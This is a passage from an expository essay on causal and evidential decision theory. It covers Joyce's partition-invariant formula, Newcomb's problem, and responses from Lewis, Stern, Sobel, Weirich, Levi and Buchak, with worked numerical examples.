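| prediction right; prediction wrong | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |
| one cell containing every world | 1 × 500,000 | 1 × 501,000 |

In the second row, the agent is 90 per cent sure that the prediction is right, but the imaged probability that it is right is only 0.5. This is because if she took one box, the prediction would be right if and only if the million is there, and she thinks there is an even chance that it is.

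A cruder causal formula would multiply each payoff by the unconditional probability of the state. This works for the first partition, where each prediction has probability 0.5. For {right, wrong}, it gives

one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

two boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

The ranking has reversed, although the agent's beliefs and desires are the same as before.

Using causal probabilities for the states fixes this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the {right, wrong} table with probabilities of conditionals and concludes that the agent should take two boxes. But the fix is incomplete if the agent still uses news values for the conjunctions. If the partition has only one cell, that cell has causal probability 1 under either act, and its conjunction with A is just A. The formula then reduces to des(A), which is 900,000 for one box and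 101,000 for two, so causal decision theory collapses into evidential decision theory. Joyce's U(A & E) prevents this because it is itself calculated with causal probabilities within the cell.

### Two kinds of supposing

Supposition can be indicative, which treats a proposition as information about the actual world, or subjunctive, which concerns what would have been the case. Schwarz illustrates the difference with *Hamlet*. If Shakespeare didn't write it, someone else did, but if he hadn't written it, probably nobody would have. In *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, Joyce (1999) says that evidential and causal theorists agree that an agent should evaluate each act on the supposition that she performs it. They disagree about which kind of supposition to use.

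To state this formally, Joyce introduces supposition functions. Write prob(X‖C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C. A supposition function must meet three conditions for every C that the agent can suppose:

- prob(·‖C) obeys the laws of probability.
- prob(C‖C) = 1.
- prob(X‖C) is at least prob(C & X), so supposing C never takes probability away from possibilities in which C is already true.

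Ordinary conditional probability and imaging both meet all three. Only conditional probability also obeys Bayes's rule, which requires supposition to preserve the relative probabilities of the possibilities in which C is true. In Newcomb's problem, w1 is nine times as probable as w2. Conditioning on taking one box keeps that ratio, while imaging makes them equally probable. Blackwell notes that imaging can't in general reproduce Jeffrey's theory, so Joyce needs the wider notion to cover both.

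The generalised Jeffrey-Bolker equation defines the desirability of X on the supposition that C:

des(X‖C) = Σ_w [prob(w & X‖C)/prob(X‖C)] des(w)

Let des(X‖A) be the desirability of X on the supposition that A. A rational agent picks an act A for which des(A‖A) is at least as high as des(B‖B) for every alternative B. des(A‖A) is Jeffrey's des(A) if supposing is conditioning, and U(A) if it is imaging. The puzzling U(A & E) is des(A & E‖A). Joyce concludes that all value is news value "viewed from some epistemic perspective".

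The book supports the equation with a representation theorem. Brad Armendt had published one for causal decision theory in 1986, but Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, still calls the lack of an adequate result the theory's main foundational shortcoming. His theorem follows the pattern of Bolker's and takes probability and preference under a supposition as basic. The 2000 paper explains the underlying idea that, for each C, the agent's beliefs and preferences given C must together meet the requirements that Jeffrey's theory places on ordinary beliefs and preferences. Joyce says that, "with proper qualifications", the theorem can serve as a foundation for both causal and evidential theory. It therefore removes an advantage that evidential theory had, but it can't settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

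### Is this the only possible form?

Joyce makes a stronger claim, that any reasonable theory of conditional utility must take the form of the generalised equation. Together with his rule of choice, the argument has four premises:

1. A rational agent judges each act by its utility on the supposition that she performs it.
2. Supposing an act produces a probability function that meets the three conditions.
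3. Any reasonable theory of utility under a supposition is partition invariant.
4. Any partition-invariant theory of utility has the form of the generalised equation.

Premise 4 is too strong. A cautious rule that values an act by its worst possible payoff is partition invariant, but it contains no probabilities. However the possibilities are divided, the lowest of the cells' worst payoffs is the same (nothing for one box, $1,000 for two). The premise holds only if utility is already a probability-weighted average. Then the argument about merging cells applies to every supposition function, provided that a world has the same value whatever the agent supposes. That proviso seems harmless, because a world includes everything she cares about, but averaging is a much larger assumption. Joyce can take it for granted because he is writing about expected utility, but partition invariance doesn't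 imply it.

Premise 3 rests on the small-worlds argument, although Joyce acknowledges that Lewis and Howard Sobel were willing to accept formulas that need a suitable partition.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the seemingly harmless premises 1 and 2 have an unwelcome consequence. Suppose an agent thinks a certain deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. She is asked to raise her hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and she cares only about giving the true answer. She should obviously raise her hand.

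Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. Suppose instead that she badly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. Nothing she does now can affect 1900, so by causal reasoning she should keep her hand down.

No theory that satisfies both premises gives both answers. If D is true and she raises her hand, then H is true. If H is true and she keeps her hand down, then D is false. Therefore

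prob(H‖down) ≤ prob(not D‖down) < prob(D‖up) ≤ prob(H‖up)

where the middle inequality is what it takes to endorse D in the first case. H is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand, so if she cares enough about H the theory tells her to raise it. Elga concludes that causal theorists must give up one of the two verdicts or give up this whole family of theories. The cases are odd, and some philosophers deny that both are genuine decisions. Still, the result counts against treating the form as beyond dispute.

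### What counts as near

The three conditions on supposition leave open which worlds are near. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the nearest worlds were those where the prediction was equally accurate, rather than those where the box had the same contents. Imaging on one box would then move the probability of w4 to w1 and that of w3 to w2. U(one box) would be 900,000 and U(two boxes) 101,000 under every partition. An agent can therefore apply Joyce's partition-invariant formula and still get the evidential answer, because the causal content of the theory lies entirely in the measure of nearness.

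Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this makes decision theory too dependent on theories of counterfactuals. In his example, the devil offers two sweets for playing a game and one for declining. The player tosses a fair coin many times and goes to hell if every toss lands heads. On some respectable accounts, including Lewis's, it is true that a fair coin wouldn't land heads every time if it were tossed a billion times. Imaging with that measure of nearness gives hell a probability of zero, so the agent plays for the extra sweet. Williams takes this as a reason to prefer versions of causal decision theory that use objective chances or a special partition.

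Joyce's 2009 account of nearness avoids the problem. It counts worlds as equally similar when they agree on every causally relevant fact that doesn't depend on the act. How the coins land does depend on playing, so the all-heads worlds are as near as the rest and receive their proportional share. If x runs over the possible combinations of the facts held fixed, imaging becomes

prob^A(E) = Σ_x prob(x) prob(E/A & x)

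But the result of this formula can depend on the choice of partition. Joyce gives invented trial data for a drug, with patients in three age groups. If one divides them only into over-65s and everyone else, the imaged probability of recovery is 0.55 with or without the drug. If one also separates the under-25s from the middle-aged, it is about 0.52 with the drug and 0.53 without. Someone who cared only about recovery would therefore be indifferent to the drug on the coarser division but refuse it on the finer one.

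Joyce says that the right division depends on whether the difference between youth and middle age affects how the drug works, which no one can settle a priori. His formula is invariant once prob^A is given, but an agent who calculates prob^A in this way still has to find a suitable partition. A defender could reply, as with coarse desirabilities, that people often have opinions about what an act would bring about without calculating them from anything finer. For example, the driver who refuses protection expects a smashed windscreen without needing a complete list of causal facts.

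## How other decision theorists have responded

Joyce's formula lets an agent divide the possibilities however she likes. David Lewis, who invented imaging, did not think causal decision theory needed this freedom. In his own version, published in 1981, the agent has to use one special partition.

### Lewis's special partition

Lewis's formula is

U(A) = Σ_K prob(K) des(A & K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of whether and how the agent's present act can affect each of the things that matter to her. The value of A & K is its ordinary Jeffrey desirability.

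The formula goes wrong with other partitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lewis's observation that if each state consists of equally good worlds, every act gets the same score. Suppose a patient cares only about surviving, which is worth 1. She thinks a medicine raises her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9, and she is as likely to take it as not, by her own estimate, so her overall probability of surviving is 0.6. If the states are "I survive" and "I die", the formula gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for taking the medicine and 0.6 for refusing it. The medicine's whole effect is on which state is true, but the formula uses the same prob(S) for both acts.

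A dependency hypothesis would instead be that the chance of survival is 0.9 with the medicine and 0.3 without it. If she is sure of this, taking the medicine scores 0.9 and refusing it scores 0.3.

Lewis can use the unconditional prob(K) only if the agent has no influence over which hypothesis is true. He argues that she has none, because a more complete hypothesis would describe any influence she had and would be true whatever she did.

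According to Stern, Joyce objects that people cannot entertain propositions this rich, much less assign them probabilities. This objection is about whether anyone can use the formula, not whether its answers are correct. Joyce himself states causal decision theory in terms of dependency hypotheses in a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*.

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proves that Lewis's and Joyce's formulas agree, assuming that there is a definite fact about what the chances would be if the agent did each act, that imaging follows those chances, and that she has no special evidence about the future, such as a crystal ball might provide. Gallow also shows that Lewis's formula has a limited invariance, since it gives the same result for two suitable partitions when one refines the other. But a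 partition is suitable only if each of its hypotheses, combined with the act, fixes the chance of every proposition, which is still far more than anyone can think through.

### Causal graphs as coarse hypotheses

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, accepts Joyce's complaint but keeps the structure of Lewis's formula. He proposes replacing complete dependency hypotheses with causal graphs over a few variables.

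His main example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher. In it, a gene causes people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer. The graph has three variables, with arrows from the gene to smoking and to cancer. A causal hypothesis pairs a graph like this with a distribution of objective chances. The distribution must make each variable probabilistically independent, given its immediate causes, of every other variable in the graph that it does not affect.

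Stern treats a decision as an intervention, which means a cause from outside the graph that sets the value of "smoking" by itself. People who smoke are more likely to have the gene, but an intervention to smoke is no evidence of the gene, so it leaves the chance of cancer where it was. Someone who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(a) stands for intervening to do a, and Stern's formula is

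U(a) = Σ_K prob(K) des(do(a) & K)

where K now runs over causal hypotheses.

These hypotheses can be coarse because a graph with three variables is compatible with many richer ones. For example, the small graph would still be correct if the gene caused cancer by changing what people like to eat. The agent may leave out any variable that is not a common cause of two variables in the graph. Under this rule, the agent in Joyce's drug example would have to separate the under-25s from the middle-aged if the difference between them affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

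Stern concedes that people often cannot know that they have included every common cause. He thinks an ideally rational agent would include anything she suspects of being one. This standard is still demanding, but much easier to meet than Lewis's. The agent must also judge how good each coarse outcome would be, so the worry about where coarse values come from applies to Stern as much as to Joyce.

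The advice to smoke depends on the assumption that choosing is intervening, which does not follow from the graph alone. Stern cites Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who think the real disagreement between evidential and causal theorists is over whether choosing is intervening.

### Stern's case against do-probabilities

Pearl has a formula that needs no special partition. It weights each outcome by its probability given the intervention:

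U(a) = Σ_y prob(y/do(a)) des(y)

Stern argues that this can bring merely evidential connections back into the evaluation of acts. Suppose an agent is certain that her act, y, has no causal connection with some fact x, and gives each of two chance distributions a 0.5 probability of being correct.

| | x | y | x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Second distribution | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
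| Agent's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

Under either distribution, x and y are independent (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). But they are dependent in the agent's own probabilities, because prob(x/y) is 0.28/0.5 = 0.56, while prob(x) is 0.5. This dependence isn't irrational, because y is evidence for the second distribution, which makes x more likely.

Suppose x is worth 100 and doing y costs 2. If the agent puts her own probabilities into Pearl's formula, doing y scores 56 − 2 = 54 and not doing y scores 44, so the formula favors doing y. Stern's formula evaluates the act separately under each distribution. It gives 0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × 58 = 48 for doing y and 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 for not doing it, so it favors not doing y. A causal theorist should side with Stern, because doing y costs 2 and does nothing to bring about x.

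The objection does not apply to Joyce's formula, which uses imaging. Since y has no effect on x, the nearest worlds where the agent does y agree with the original worlds about x. Imaging on y therefore moves the 0.22 probability of "x without y" to "x and y", which already has probability 0.28. The probability of x after imaging is 0.5, and Joyce's formula gives 48 and 50, as Stern's does.

It could still apply to an agent who calculates her imaged probabilities by Joyce's 2009 method, which averages over the facts that her act can't change. If those facts include which distribution is correct, she gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If she leaves out both the distribution and x, she gets 0.56. A defender of Pearl could fix the problem the same way, by calculating the probability of x under each distribution and then averaging.

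Joyce suggested to Stern that Pearl could also be defended by arguing that an agent with these probabilities does not face a genuine decision, though Joyce's own theory does not need this defence. Stern sees no reason to accept it, since the agent is certain that nothing in the model determines her choice.

### Supposing an act and supposing a state

Howard Sobel and Paul Weirich obtain partition invariance by a different route. Sobel starts from a sum over possible worlds, as Joyce does, and asks which coarser calculations give the same total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem he published in 1994, that under his assumptions

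U(A) = Σ_S prob(S) U(A given S)

for any partition of states. The states keep their unconditional probabilities. All the causal reasoning goes into U(A given S), which Weirich interprets as the utility of the outcome that A would produce if S in fact obtains.

Weirich had argued in 1980 that the value of the conjunction "A and S" is the wrong quantity to use here. In his example, a person is considering a bet that the capital of Missouri is Jefferson City. For the state in which the capital is St. Louis, the person should ask what would happen if they were to bet, given that St. Louis *is* the capital. They suppose the bet subjunctively because they want to know its effects, but they suppose the state indicatively because they are unsure what the facts are. Supposing the state subjunctively would mean asking what would follow if Missouri's history had been different. A conjunction combines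 the act and the state, so it allows only one kind of supposition for both.

Newcomb's problem shows how this compares with Joyce's formula. We can partition the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Given either one, the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold the million or nothing, so taking one box would be worth 500,000 on average and taking two would be worth 501,000.

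| Act | Joyce | Sobel and Weirich |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 | 0.9 × 500,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = 500,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 | 0.9 × 501,000 + 0.1 × 501,000 = 501,000 |

The entries differ but the totals agree, because both calculations count all of the probability exactly once. Joyce images on the act and then conditions on the state, which groups the probability by the cell in which it ends up. This calculation conditions on the state and then images on the act, so it groups the probability by the cell in which it started.

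Weirich is more cautious than Sobel about the simple formula. He endorses it for partitions whose states are probabilistically independent of the act, and has a longer one for the rest:

U(A) = Σ_S prob(S if A) U(A given (S if A))

When the agent takes one box and the prediction is right, this formula multiplies 0.5 by 1,000,000, as Joyce's does. The two formulas match cell by cell whenever each world has a single nearest world where the agent does A.

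Weirich also has a formula that does not use states. Suppose someone has only two basic desires, for health (worth 4) and wisdom (worth 8), and an act gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Summing over the combinations gives 0.25 × (12 + 4 + 8 + 0) = 6. Taking each desire separately gives the same result, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. This is much easier than listing worlds, but it assumes that the values add up. If health were worth more to someone wise, the shortcut could fail.

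### Probabilities for one's own acts

In 2001 the *Philosophical Review* described Joyce's book as a significant contribution to both causal and noncausal decision theory. But Isaac Levi, who held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", rejected both Jeffrey's theory and Joyce's because they let an agent assign probabilities to her own acts while she is choosing among them.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose an agent can do a or b and prefers a. Someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she does a. Because she controls the outcome, she can take the bet, do a and collect, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 10. If betting rates measure probabilities, she must be certain that she will do a. But then b is no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has no choice left to which a rule could apply. He thinks that probabilities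 for acts make the rules of choice empty if they determine expected values and are useless if they don't, though he does not claim that such probabilities are contradictory.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that an agent may be willing to take the bet along with doing a but unwilling to take it on its own. Levi answered that someone who is deliberating never faces the bet on its own, because whether she does a is also up to her.

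Joyce (2002) replies in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* that causal decision theory does not require agents to predict their acts, and that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Liu and Price (2019) quote the reply at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he sees no danger of it as long as an act's probability does not enter into the expected utility of any act.

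In Newcomb's problem, the agent's probability of taking one box, q, can affect the expected utilities in Joyce's formula. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the probability that the million is there is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. The expected utilities of both acts therefore rise with q, but taking two boxes stays ahead by 1,000 whatever q is. The agent could also have an opinion about the contents of the box without deriving it from q.

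Joyce's general theory of supposition is harder to free from act probabilities. It requires prob(X‖C) to be at least prob(C & X). If C is an act and acts have no probabilities, prob(C & X) is in general undefined. Levi's objection would therefore leave the causal formula usable, but Joyce would have to restate the theory that unites it with Jeffrey's.

Joyce also gives a positive argument for these probabilities. An agent's belief that she will decide on an act can be self-fulfilling, so her growing confidence in it is evidence that it is true. On his account, she makes up her mind by becoming certain of what she will decide. Liu and Price think the dispute is largely verbal, because what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief is what philosophers in the tradition from Frank Ramsey to Levi call an intention. They may be right about the psychology, but that doesn't settle whether the formal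 theory should assign probabilities to acts.

Elliott (2017) points out in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that Savage's theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states, so it can't show that a rational person's beliefs about acts and their outcomes obey the laws of probability. Elliott also finds it implausible that deliberation crowds out prediction.

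### A test for theories of risk

Decision theorists have also used partition invariance to examine theories that depart from expected utility. Lara Buchak designed risk-weighted expected utility, presented in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), to accommodate people who care about risk itself. It starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p².

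Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, consider a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now merge the two worse outcomes. Between them they form an even gamble on 0 or 1, with a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The gamble now has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, so its value is

1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9

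Ordinary expected utility is 1 both before and after the merger.

Choosing another value for the merged outcome won't solve the problem, because the value needed depends on what else is in the gamble. A value of 3/8 would restore the total of 5/9. But if the third outcome were worth −1 instead of 2, the merged outcome would need to be worth 1/4 to keep the total the same as before merging. Valuing each act by its worst outcome is even more cautious and is partition invariant, so caution alone doesn't cause the problem.

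Buchak accepts that her theory depends on the partition, and holds that it applies only to final outcomes, whose value to the agent doesn't depend on any further facts. These are the outcomes of Savage's grand world. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this restriction undermines her main example, a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because switching from A to B makes the same change as switching from D to C. Each switch replaces a 0.11 chance of $1 million with a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing.

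Buchak's theory allows the combination if $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. But a millionaire may still fall ill or lose everything in a lawsuit, so Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a range of possible lives. The utilities of these lives follow a bell curve centred on the prize's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Gamble | Small-world value | Grand-world value |
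|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 0.01 nothing, 0.89 $1 million, 0.10 $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 0.90 nothing, 0.10 $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D: 0.89 nothing, 0.11 $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

B now beats A, because A's attraction was its certainty and nothing is certain in the grand world. C still beats D, so the theory ranks the gambles the same way expected utility does.

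Other settings can restore the usual preferences, but Thoma and Weisberg find them implausible. They tried functions of the form r(p) = p^x. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values of x from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work. At 0.19, only a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6 works, and at 0.2 they found none. Even x = 2 is extreme, since it means refusing an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100. A standard deviation of 0.1 means being almost completely certain that no misfortune will cancel out the million. They also let wealth reduce the uncertainty, since rich people can absorb more setbacks, but only very specific combinations worked. They acknowledge that other risk functions, or more realistic models of a life, might do better.

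A defender of Buchak could deny that agents must use the grand world. Edward McClennen wrote in 1990 that an agent has to stop describing outcomes in more detail at some point, and that wherever she stops, the outcomes are "black boxes" whose contents do not matter to her evaluation. On this view, someone who treats $1 million as a final outcome is entitled to prefer A. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the same person will care about interest rates or illness in other decisions. What she ultimately values would then change with how she framed each choice, and they suspect most decision theorists won't accept that.

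Thoma and Weisberg conclude that even an agent who accepts Buchak's theory as the ideal would do better to use expected utility as her rule of thumb. Buchak herself notes that, under plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend much the same choices in the grand world. Expected utility gives the same answer in a small world as in the grand one, provided the coarse values are correct, while Buchak's theory may not. So it doesn't help her theory to say that people use small worlds only because they can't manage the grand one.
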